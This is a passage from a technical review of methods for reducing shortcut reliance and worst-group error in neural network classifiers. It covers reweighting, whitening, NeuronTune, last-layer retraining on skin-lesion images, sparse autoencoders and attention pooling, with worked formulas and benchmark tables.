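where k is the number of coordinates, n the number of examples, σ² the noise variance and D the difference between the intercepts. Suppose the group is 10 percent of the data and should count for 50 percent, with 49 coordinates and σ = D = 1. With 500 examples, the best weight is 29 percent. With 5,000 examples it is 46 percent, and it approaches 50 as the data grow.

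The opposite correction can also be right. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the weight on a rare class that makes the error rates of two classes equal. With unlimited data, this weight is the ratio r of the two class sizes. With limited data it is larger:

r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the rare class's share and δ the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. If the rare class is 20 percent of the data and there are five examples per coordinate, the weight should be 7 instead of 4. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can make the error rates equal. In tests on hair type in CelebA, they counted only the few directions that held 99 percent of the variation. With 20 examples, the larger weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the ratio of class sizes.

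The two formulas differ because they have different goals. Holstege and colleagues minimise the average error over a target population, and heavy weights raise that error by adding variance. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worse-off class. A small sample tilts the fit towards the common class, and a heavier weight on the rare class offsets this. Both formulas give equal weighting only in the limit of unlimited data.

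### When the errors lie elsewhere

AFR and error-based selection replace group labels with a guess that the people the first model misclassifies belong to the groups that matter. Representation neutralization makes a similar guess by taking proxy labels from a bias-amplified network. Such guesses can be poor. In the census table, only 60 of the head's 398 errors are on women with high incomes, the worst group, while 320 are on men.

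Even so, weighting errors works here. If each error counts 20 times as much as a correct prediction, the weighted totals are 1,240 women with high incomes and 1,242 with low ones, and 4,020 men with high incomes and 4,060 with low ones. The odds of a high income are then about 1 to 1 for both genders, so gender hardly helps to predict income. This happens because the model misclassifies women more often than men among high earners, and men more often than women among low earners.

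If the first model does not use gender at all, like the attribute-free head in the three-coordinate example, its errors are spread evenly over the groups. Weighting those errors does not change the correlation, so income and gender still agree in 90 percent of the weighted data. Using gender would therefore lower a refitted head's loss, just as it did before the weighting. AFR's penalty for moving away from the old head would limit this effect, but error weighting could make a fair model less fair.

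A head can also violate demographic parity when its error rate is the same in every group. If the head were right for 80 percent of people in each of the four groups of the census table, it would predict a high income for 26 percent of women and 38 percent of men. Error weights would multiply every group by the same factor, so the groups' relative weights would not change.

Errors can also have causes unrelated to groups, such as mislabelling. If the recorded label is wrong and the first model is 95 percent sure of the correct one, the example has p = 0.05. With γ = 4, AFR gives it about 37 times the weight of a correctly labelled example with p = 0.95 in the same class. The method of Qiao and colleagues avoids this because it uses a clean target set to determine the weights. When they flipped up to 40 percent of the class labels in the held-out data, worst-group accuracy barely fell, and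 almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights near zero.

### Group labels used for tuning

Most methods presented as training without group labels still need them for tuning, as Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out about DFR's rivals. Qiu and colleagues choose AFR's penalty strength, stopping point and γ by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. Tuning takes few labels, though. On Waterbirds, AFR got nearly all its gain with five labelled examples, while DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than standard training. LaBonte and colleagues also tuned SELF on group labels and found that 1 percent of them sufficed. Their 95/5 split experiment is the exception, since they tuned nothing and used no group labels.

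Methods that train without group labels often still use them elsewhere. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method it compares by worst-group accuracy, including the methods that use no group labels in training. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats group labels as unavailable during training, but uses 3 to 15 percent of the group-labelled validation data, partly to train a model that predicts the attribute. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their method as needing no training-group labels, but it fits its final head to a group-balanced validation set, as DFR does.

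This matters most for groups nobody has thought of. Someone who doesn't know that a model relies on gender would not think to measure accuracy for blond men, so they could not use it to choose γ. Settings tuned to protect one known group may also be wrong for another.

Many error-based methods look for minority examples early in training, before the network has fitted everything, and people usually use group-labelled data to choose when to look. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to avoid this tuning by training the network to convergence, blurring each training image and recording whether the prediction changes. The idea is that the network classifies most images by a shared rule that still works after blurring, but has memorised the exceptions individually, so blurring is more likely to change their predictions.

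On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70 percent of the minority images and for 7.3 and 3.5 percent of the images in the two majority groups. Because the majority groups are so large, only 169 of the 462 images flagged this way belonged to a minority group. Retraining the whole network, with flagged and unflagged images of each class sampled equally often, raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent using true group labels. Kumar ran this experiment once, on one dataset, and did not test other amounts of blur. Blurring may work less well for a shortcut that depends on fine detail, because the blur would remove the shortcut.

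## Whitening the representation before fitting the head

Class balancing, AFR and SELF change which examples train the head, or how much each one counts. Holstege and colleagues (2026) keep the skewed examples and instead rescale the representation by whitening it. Their method needs no knowledge of the shortcut and no group labels, even for tuning, but it assumes that the shortcut lies along directions in which the representation varies a lot.

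### Eigenvalues and whitening

The covariance matrix of a 50-number representation has 50 rows and 50 columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and every other cell measures how much two coordinates rise and fall together. Any such matrix has 50 mutually perpendicular directions along which the representation's values are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions.

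In the skewed data of the three-coordinate example, the eigenvalues are 13.6, 1.2 and 1.0. The representation varies most along a direction very close to (3, 2, 1), the mean representation of high-income men. This variance is large because income and gender agree for 90 percent of people, and when they agree, they shift the representation the same way. A head that used only this direction would be right for about 70 percent of the people for whom income and gender disagree.

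Whitening subtracts the mean from each representation, projects the result onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that every coordinate has a variance of 1. The step is reversible, so every linear head on the whitened representation is equivalent to a linear head on the original one. Whitening can therefore help only by changing which head the fit selects.

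### Why an ordinary head favours wide directions

Logistic regression usually comes with a penalty, τ times the sum of the squared weights. Let v_k be the weight on whitened direction k and λ_k that direction's eigenvalue. A head on the original representation needs a weight of only v_k/√λ_k to produce the same scores, because the values along that direction are √λ_k times larger. Written in terms of v, its penalty is

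τ·Σ v_k²/λ_k.

The penalty for the same effect on the scores is therefore 13.6 times as large along the narrowest direction in the example as along the widest. On the whitened representation, the penalty is τ·Σ v_k², which weights all directions equally.

Dropping the penalty does not always remove the preference for wide directions. If a linear head can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent without the penalty moves towards the largest-margin head, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among heads that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The penalty uses the same sum, so the largest-margin head also favours wide directions, where smaller weights produce the same difference in scores.

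The next table gives the accuracy of least-squares heads in the three-coordinate example where income and gender disagree, assuming unlimited data. Under a very strong penalty, the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach fixed values, and only the ratios affect the predictions.

| Representation | Skewed data, no penalty | Skewed data, very strong penalty | Balanced data, no penalty | Balanced data, very strong penalty |
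|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 81.4% |
| Standardised | 83.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 76.0% |
| Whitened | 83.4% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

Whitening keeps the regularization penalty from distorting the head, but it does not correct for skewed training data, so a head fitted to such data still uses gender.

Standardising, the rescaling step in DFR, gives each coordinate a variance of 1, but correlated coordinates still produce a direction with high variance. In the example, the direction with the most variance accounts for 86 percent of the total before standardising and 79 percent after. Standardising also enlarges the third coordinate, which measures only gender, relative to the other two. Under a strong penalty, the head then relies more on gender than on income, and when the two disagree it does worse than guessing.

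A weak penalty would avoid these losses, but with limited data the head needs some penalty to prevent overfitting. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove for linear regression that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut. Tuning the penalty for average performance therefore does not remove the problem.

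### What the theorem guarantees

Holstege and colleagues prove a result for the kind of data they simulate. One coordinate is the label y plus noise of standard deviation σ. A second is the shortcut a plus the same amount of noise, with the sum multiplied by a scale γ. Another q coordinates contain only noise. In the simulation, σ is 0.1, γ is 5 and the correlation ρ between y and a is 0.8.

A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut affects the scores as much as a weight of 1 on the task signal, but it adds only 0.04 to the squared norm of the weights, compared with 1 for the task signal. The ordinary head therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and fits the exceptions through the noise coordinates, which doesn't help it classify new examples.

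For the largest-margin head on whitened data, with ζ = 1 + σ², the theorem gives these limits:

task weight → (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²)

shortcut weight → ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²))

With the simulation's numbers, the task weight is 0.37/0.3801, or about 0.973, and the shortcut weight is 0.008/1.9005, or about 0.004. The shortcut coordinate is five times as large as the task coordinate, so flipping the shortcut shifts the score about 2 percent as much as flipping the task signal.

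The limits hold when the two classes are exactly equal in size and both the number of examples n and the number of noise coordinates q grow without bound, with q/n approaching a value ψ above 1. The theorem thus describes representations with more coordinates than examples. The Waterbirds training set has fewer coordinates (2,048) than examples (4,795 images). For that case, Holstege and colleagues prove only a special version, in which the task signal and the shortcut contain no noise and the whitened head uses the task signal alone.

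Both limits are the weights least squares would give with unlimited data, so the whitened head here corresponds to the skewed head of the three-coordinate example. The low reliance on the shortcut also depends on the low noise. If σ is 1 instead of 0.1, flipping the shortcut shifts the score 59 percent as much as flipping the task signal.

Whitening can also enlarge noise. When there are about as many coordinates as examples, some estimated eigenvalues are close to zero, and dividing by their square roots inflates directions that hold nothing useful. By the theorem, the noise coordinates add a variance of about 0.0097/(ψ − 1) to the score of a new example. This is a standard deviation of 0.1 at ψ = 2 but about 1 at ψ = 1.01, as large as the signal. Plain whitening did poorly at that point in the simulations. Holstege and colleagues therefore correct each estimated eigenvalue for the limited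 sample before dividing, although this made no significant difference on the benchmarks.

### Results on three benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They then refitted the head to the training representations, weighting the classes equally on the two image tasks, and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy on validation data.

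On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardising. Standardising therefore lowered it by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing, an effect in the same direction as in the table above. Whitening also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Results were similar with two newer encoders, DINO for images and DeBERTa for text, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

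To test this explanation, they divided the variance of each head's scores by the sum of its squared weights. A high value means the head uses high-variance directions. Whitening lowered this value on all three datasets, including MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy stayed the same. The negation words that serve as the shortcut in MultiNLI may not lie along a high-variance direction, and the head may need them to recognise some relations between sentences.

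### Deleting coordinates: NeuronTune

*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) also works without group labels, but it deletes coordinates instead of rescaling them. For each class and coordinate, it takes the coordinate's median size among misclassified held-out examples and subtracts the median among correctly classified ones. If the difference is positive, the coordinate tends to be larger when the network is wrong. The method sets every such coordinate to zero, refits the head on class-balanced data, and repeats.

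| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head on training data, nothing deleted | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| NeuronTune, head fitted to training data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| NeuronTune, head fitted to half the validation data | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| DFR with true group labels, same half | 92.4% | 87.0% | 70.8% | 81.8% |

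Deleting coordinates brought large gains on every dataset except CivilComments, and NeuronTune matched DFR without using group labels. On Waterbirds, however, much of the gain came from the validation data, since LaBonte and colleagues reached 92.6 percent with a class-balanced head fitted to such data, without deleting any coordinates. The method also needs new examples to find the coordinates. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data instead, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was only 42.0 percent.

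On CelebA, multiplying the selected coordinates by 0.2 did not help. It gave 71.5 percent, compared with 73.0 percent when they were left unchanged and 87.3 percent when they were set to zero. A refitted linear head can cancel the factor of 0.2 by making the corresponding weights five times larger, unless a penalty discourages large weights. It can undo the rescaling from whitening in the same way.

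NeuronTune has more trouble with attributes spread across several coordinates. The skewed head in the three-coordinate example mostly misclassifies high-income women and low-income men, and none of the three coordinates is typically larger for them than for the people it classifies correctly. NeuronTune would therefore delete no coordinates and leave the head unchanged.

### Whitening on top of other methods

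Holstege and colleagues added whitening to DFR, AFR and a simplified NeuronTune on the same three datasets. Compared with no preprocessing, it raised worst-group accuracy in two of the nine combinations of method and dataset, DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. It lowered the accuracy of NeuronTune on MultiNLI by 0.8 points, and the other six differences were not significant. According to them, whitening rarely helped because these methods already produce heads that rely much less on high-variance directions.

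The small amount of fitting data may be another reason. The Waterbirds validation set they used has only 13 waterbirds on land, so a group-balanced sample contains 52 images to fit 2,048 weights. The smallest validation group has 182 people in CelebA and 613 sentence pairs in MultiNLI. With so few images, the result depends heavily on the penalty, which is the part of the fit that whitening changes.

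### When the attribute varies little

Whitening makes every direction equally easy for the head to use, including those with low variance. In the theorem, the shortcut's weight is inversely proportional to its scale γ, so the shortcut's effect on the score does not depend on γ. Whitening therefore helps when γ is large and can hurt when it is small.

Under a very strong penalty, each weight of an ordinary head is proportional to its coordinate's covariance with the label. For the two informative coordinates with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, flipping the shortcut then shifts the score 0.8γ² times as much as flipping the task signal. This ratio is 20 for γ = 5 and 0.03 for γ = 0.2. After whitening, it is 0.59 in both cases, so whitening would greatly reduce reliance on the shortcut when γ = 5 and greatly increase it when γ = 0.2.

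Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a similar reversal when training whole networks. They added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the digit. Ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest feature first, whereas the Muon training algorithm learns all features at about the same rate. On images without the pixel, gradient descent did better when the added pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was intense.

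Sensitive attributes do not always lie along high-variance directions, so the usual check, plotting the principal components, can miss them. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) saw no clear pattern for sex, race or age in such plots. Yet a small neural network predicted sex from the representations of all six models they tested, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.97. The differences between the average representations of women and men were small and spread over many coordinates.

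In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) classified gender from a face-recognition network's representation with 91.1 percent accuracy, although gender explained less than half a percent of the variance of the average coordinate. The direction that best separated men from women lay mainly among principal components 150 to 200 of 512. Some gender information also appeared in components 2 to 10, so both high-variance and low-variance directions carried it.

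The training task also affects whether group differences appear in the leading components. Glocker and colleagues found no obvious pattern for sex or race in the first four components of a network trained only to detect disease. When they trained the network to predict sex and race too, the first component captured sex. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that men and women differed clearly on all four leading components of a foundation model. Whitening is more likely to help with that model than with the disease network, but checking this requires group labels for at least a small sample.

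### Whether balance already explains the gains

Hill and colleagues found no gain from retraining the head on data as skewed as the encoder's training data. In their main comparison, Holstege and colleagues also trained heads on data as skewed as the encoder's, and whitening still improved them on two of three datasets. The findings are compatible because Hill and colleagues varied the balance of the data but did not change the representation. In the three-coordinate example, balancing the data raises the accuracy of an unpenalised fit, while whitening keeps the penalty from reducing the head's accuracy below that level.

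The two papers are harder to reconcile on the largest-margin head. Holstege and colleagues' theory starts from that head, but Hill and colleagues' retrained heads never reached it. The known worst-case bound on the remaining difference after t steps is proportional to log(log t)/log t, which falls only from 0.28 to 0.19 between a thousand and a million steps. This does not undermine the benchmark results, because Holstege and colleagues used an explicit penalty and ran every fit until it converged, so the penalty formula applies directly. The theorem is a weaker guide to a head trained briefly without a penalty, although gradient descent also learns faster along wide directions.

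Whitening improved DFR's results on Waterbirds even though the groups in those samples were already equal in size. This is the most direct evidence that balance is not the full explanation.

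## Features that mix the signal and the shortcut: skin lesions and stacked images

In the three-coordinate example, a head fitted to group-balanced data still used gender, because gender and income overlapped in the representation. Researchers have looked for similar remaining reliance on shortcuts in real image networks by examining which neurons (coordinates of the representation) the new head keeps, and by changing the shortcut in an image and measuring how much the prediction changes.

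### Coloured patches on benign lesions

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to the task of classifying photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) as malignant or benign. In the training data, 46 percent of the 14,445 benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin and none of the 1,914 malignant ones do, so a patch always means a benign lesion.

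DFR needs examples from all four groups, but no photograph showed a malignant lesion with a patch. Le and colleagues created this group by inserting patches into 60 malignant photographs for the held-out set and 479 for the test set. They then had 60 held-out photographs per group, or 240 in total, to fit the 2,048 weights of a new head on a ResNet-50. The table gives average accuracies over five runs.

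| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All test photographs | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Among photographs without a patch, DFR cut the share of cancers missed from 36 to 14 percent but raised the share of benign lesions flagged as cancer from 6 to 22 percent. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under standard training, so they report a gain in worst-group accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 percent. After retraining, however, the lowest accuracy is 77.7 percent, for benign lesions without a patch.

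Much of this exchange probably has little to do with patches. The training data are 88 percent benign, while the held-out set has equal classes, so the new head predicts cancer more readily for all images. The average accuracy of the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent.

The average for the two groups with patches rose much more, from 82.5 to 97.2 percent. The new head did better with a patch in both classes, whereas a head that treated patches as evidence of a benign lesion would do better on benign lesions with patches and worse on malignant ones. This may be because every patch on a malignant lesion was artificial and every patch on a benign lesion was real. Balancing the groups stops the presence of a patch from predicting the label, but the appearance of the patch still predicts it perfectly. A head that could tell artificial patches from real ones would classify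 both groups correctly without using the lesion.

The network from standard training recognised malignant lesions equally often with and without an inserted patch. This fits this explanation, because it suggests that the network did not treat inserted patches as it treated real ones. The test photographs can't confirm or rule out the explanation, because their patches came from the same procedure. In general, balancing only removes shortcuts that the group labels describe.

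### Neurons for the lesion, the patch and both

On average, 96 percent of the new head's weights on the skin data were exactly zero, leaving about 80 neurons in use. On Waterbirds, 65 percent were zero. Le and colleagues interpret the zero weights as a sign that those features are irrelevant. But DFR's L1 penalty can also remove coordinates that carry task signal, as it did in the three-coordinate example.

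They then examined activation maps, which show how strongly a neuron responds at each position in the image before the network averages over positions. Some neurons with large weights in the new head responded only to the lesion, even when there was a patch in the photograph. Some neurons with zero weight responded to the patch, the surrounding skin or the edges of the image, and hardly at all to the lesion. Other neurons were mixed, responding to the centre of the lesion when there was no patch, but mainly to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed neurons.

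A linear head can sometimes cancel the patch in a mixed neuron by subtracting a neuron that responds only to the patch, just as the third coordinate helped cancel gender in the three-coordinate example. If DFR sets the patch-only neuron's weight to zero, the head can no longer do this subtraction, even though the zero weight looks like a success.

The subtraction works only if the neuron's responses to the lesion and the patch add together. If a patch suppresses the response to the lesion, subtraction cannot restore the lesion signal in photographs with patches. The activation maps suggest suppression but do not prove it, because such maps usually scale colours to the strongest activation in each image. An unchanged response to the lesion would therefore look weaker next to a strong response to a patch.

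How closely an image's representation matches the sum of its parts' representations depends on the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, made 300,000 images by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared each image's representation with the sum of the representations of the object and background alone. The cosine similarity was 0.90 to 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP, two models trained to match images with text. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, it was 0.63 to 0.75. These scores probably overstate additivity, because image representations in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the image shows. The ranking still suggests that subtracting a background's representation is easier in the models trained with text.

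Le and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether heat-map methods correctly identify what a network uses, and that results on one skin dataset may not carry over to others. A neuron that responds to the lesion may also miss what matters medically, such as its asymmetry or border. Their evidence that the whole head still uses patches consists of heat maps for three benign photographs. In two of them, the new head's map was still bright at the patch, although brighter at the lesion. Some of the same researchers also worked on *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), which relies less on visual inspection and introduces a numerical score for how much a neuron depends on the shortcut.

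The maps partly conflict with *Complexity Matters* by Qiu and colleagues, which found that separate neurons carried the shortcut and the task signal. For image tasks, they fitted one head to predict the label and another to predict the shortcut, and very few neurons had large weights in both. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because a mixed neuron can get a large weight in one head and a small one in the other if purer neurons are available for the second task.

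### Unmixing neurons with a sparse autoencoder

When single neurons mix the signal and the shortcut, another set of coordinates may separate them. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them near zero, and rebuilds the representation from that list. They set to zero the 1 percent of the new numbers that correlated most strongly with the shortcut, rebuilt the representation and passed it to the original head, which they did not retrain.

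On their version of the skin data, the worst group under standard training was malignant lesions with patches. The next table gives worst-group accuracy by number of labelled examples per group.

| Network and data | Standard training | DFR, 25 labels | Autoencoder, 25 labels | DFR, 200 labels | Autoencoder, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
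| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

With a ResNet-50 and 25 labels per group, DFR lowered worst-group accuracy on the skin data, while the autoencoder more than doubled it. The representation therefore contained enough information for a better result, but 25 labels per group were too few for DFR to use it. With 200 labels, DFR nearly matched the autoencoder. With AlexNet, an older and weaker network, DFR beat the autoencoder on both datasets at 200 labels, so the autoencoder does not reliably separate the signals in every encoder.

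Ahsan and colleagues also tried using labels from only one class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. On the ResNet-50, this barely changed the results for the skin data (74.3 percent with 25 labels per group). This matters when one group has almost no examples, as in the ISIC photographs, because DFR can't work with a missing group, and inserting artificial patches to fill it may create a new shortcut.

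### Swapping one half of a stacked image

Chew and Wang measured reliance on the shortcut by changing the input, so they did not have to interpret heat maps. They used Dominoes images with ten classes of photographs and paired each class with a specific digit in 95 percent of the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, then refitted its head on 1,000 images in which the digit did not predict the class.

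For each image, they replaced the photograph with one from another image and added up the absolute changes in the network's outputs. They then restored the photograph and did the same with the digit. Calling these totals E_photo and E_digit, they define the Core Effect Percentage (CEP) as

CEP = average over images of E_photo/(E_photo + E_digit), times 100%.

Suppose that, for one image, swapping the photograph changes the outputs by a total of 1.2 and swapping the digit changes them by 0.4. The ratio is 1.2/1.6, or 75 percent. If the changes for a second image are 0.9 and 0.1, its ratio is 90 percent, and the CEP for the pair is the average, 82.5 percent. A network that used only the photograph would score 100 percent, and one that used only the digit would score 0 percent.

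| Model | CEP |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with a two-layer head | 83.0% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention pooling with a new head | 95.2% |
| Standard training on data without the shortcut | 95.6% |

Even the network trained without the shortcut reacted slightly to the digit, so 95.6 percent is the realistic ceiling. DFR closed 46 percent of the gap between standard training and that ceiling, and attention pooling closed 98 percent. Because CEP is a ratio, it can also rise when a network reacts more strongly to the photograph while its reaction to the digit stays the same.

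In the three-coordinate example, the equivalent measure is w·u/(w·u + w·d), which is 64 percent for the skewed head, 79 percent for the balanced head and 100 percent for the attribute-free head. The balanced head's 79 percent is close to DFR's 81.6 percent even though the example has no images, so we cannot tell from DFR's score alone where in the network the overlap arises.

In the other rows, making the head deeper raised CEP by only 1.4 points, so the head's linearity is not the main limit. The largest gain came from changing the averaging step just before the head, a step with no weights of its own.

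### How average pooling merges separate signals

A convolutional encoder produces a grid of values for each channel, called a feature map. The encoder in this experiment produces 512 feature maps. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, and the head receives the resulting 512 numbers.

Chew and Wang applied the swap test to the maps before pooling. Each map as a whole reacted about equally to the photograph and the digit, with a CEP near 50 percent. But individual positions within a map often had a CEP close to 0 or 100 percent. The signals were mixed across channels but separate in space, and averaging over positions mixed them in the representation.

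A linear head cannot undo this by giving some positions less weight. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, writes the head's score for an image as an average of its scores at each position:

w·(average of h_i) + b = average of (w·h_i + b),

where h_i is the list of channel values at position i. Every position counts equally and has the same weights. To ignore the digit, those weights must cancel the digit's pattern across the channels while keeping the photograph's pattern.

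The three-coordinate example can be extended to show how averaging positions can reduce accuracy. Suppose one position holds 2y·u plus noise and a second holds 2a·d plus noise, with noise variance 2 at each. Their average is y·u + a·d plus noise of variance 1. This is the representation used before, on which no linear head could exceed 92.1 percent accuracy in both disagreeing groups. A head that used only the first position, with weights u, would be 99.9 percent accurate in every group.

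The remedy depends on whether u and d point in the same direction. If they point in different directions, every channel may be mixed, but a linear head can still subtract the attribute, though it loses some signal. This applies to the worked example and to additive mixed neurons in the skin photographs. If u and d have the same direction and length, the average for a person with y = 1 and a = −1 is the same, apart from noise, as for a person with y = −1 and a = 1. No head, however deep, can then use the average to distinguish the two groups, although the separate positions would still make it easy. Most real encoders probably fall between these extremes, and DFR's partial success on Dominoes suggests that pooling had not completely erased the difference.

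Karjauv found evidence of lost signal in ordinary classifiers too. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, five pretrained networks correctly classified 3.8 to 23.3 percent of images. The same heads, applied to each position separately, predicted the right class at one or more positions in 30.6 to 56.9 percent of images. The second measure is easier to satisfy, because each image offers many chances to be right and the networks don't indicate which position to trust.

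### Attention pooling

Chew and Wang's method, Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weights depend on what each position contains, so they can follow an object that appears in different places.

The method learns several lists of numbers called queries. It multiplies each query and the channel values at each position by learned matrices, then takes their dot product to get a score. A softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If two positions score 3 and 0, their weights are about 95 percent (e³/(e³ + 1)) and 5 percent, whereas average pooling would give each 50 percent. In the two-position example, a 95-to-5 split in favour of the income position raises accuracy to 99.9 percent where income and gender disagree.

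DAR runs this step twice, first to adjust the queries to the image and then to collect the features with the adjusted queries. It uses several sets of matrices in parallel, averages the results over the queries, and passes the average to a linear head. Chew and Wang train the attention layers and the head together on the balanced set and keep the convolutional encoder frozen.

The comparison used six benchmarks, with 1,000 balanced images for retraining and three runs each. Spawrious contains generated photographs of dog breeds against different landscapes, and SpuCo Animals has two classes of birds and two of dogs. In both, the background is the shortcut. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. The accuracies below are averages over all test images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class, not worst-group accuracies.

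| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | DAR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% | 76.7% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 82.2% |

DAR beat DFR on all six datasets by 1.2 to 4.0 points, though the gain on CelebA is within the variation between runs. On Dominoes, DAR removed nearly all the measurable reliance on the digit, but accuracy rose by only 3.4 points, less than half of what DFR had gained over standard training. Remaining reliance on the shortcut changes the outputs for many images without changing the predicted class. The Waterbirds results are far below the 92.9 percent that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for DFR, mainly because these encoders started from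 random weights.

The attention layers give DAR much more capacity than DFR. With 512 channels, each layer has about a million weights (four 512-by-512 matrices), while a linear head with ten classes has about 5,000. Capacity alone doesn't explain the gain, though, because on SpuCo Animals, retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head involved even more weights and did worse than DAR.

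Chew and Wang also trained the same attention layers to predict the digit, and the CEP fell to 6.1 percent. The frozen feature maps still held the digit in full, and attention could select it as easily as the photograph. Like any new head, DAR needs data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

Attention pooling depends on the two signals being in different positions. On coloured digits, where colour and shape share the same pixels, DAR did about as well as DFR. A representation of census answers has no positions, so the method cannot help with the income example. Hair colour and gender in CelebA fall between these cases because the relevant regions of a face partly overlap.

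### Where to cut the network

DAR keeps the convolutional layers frozen but moves the boundary between encoder and head to just before pooling. Part of the apparent limit of retraining the head may therefore come from where people place that boundary. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) moved it further back by fitting linear heads to earlier layers of frozen networks. They compared the best of these heads with one on the last layer's representation, using data from the shifted distribution for both.

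With ResNets, the earlier layer was 16.8 points better on coloured digits and 6.3 points better in worst-group accuracy on MultiCelebA, a version of the celebrity photographs. In three other comparisons, which used vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. Coloured digits are the case where attention pooling did not help. The two papers used different networks, but together they suggest that in such images the later layers merge colour and shape before pooling does.

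Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separate the error a new head can repair from the error it can't by comparing three error rates on clean test data. Suppose a network trained on skewed data is wrong 30 percent of the time, the same encoder with a head trained on clean data 15 percent, and a network trained entirely on clean data 10 percent. The skewed head then accounts for 15 of the 20 extra points. The other 5 come from task signal that the encoder has lost, which they call forgetting. In their experiments, the head and encoder train at the same time to keep the learning conditions comparable, so the numbers are not exactly those of DFR.

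Tsoy and Konstantinov repeated the comparison with the boundary between frozen and retrained layers at different depths, for four image networks and three datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. No single block of layers accounted for the whole loss. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the task signal. Retraining from an earlier layer can therefore recover signal that the later layers lose, but the frozen layers below still encode the shortcut. The pattern varied so much between datasets and networks that they recommend choosing the layers to retrain separately for each case.

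In transformers, signals can also mix across positions before pooling. Karjauv tested two image networks that use attention throughout, Swin and MaxViT. Their heads assigned the object's class to at least one background position in about 90 percent of ImageNet photographs. That share fell to 36 to 38 percent when Karjauv covered the object, so much of the evidence at those positions had come from the object itself. If a shortcut spreads between positions in the same way, choosing positions just before the head will remove less of it than in the convolutional networks that Chew and Wang tested.

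## Gender, race and age in frozen face embeddings

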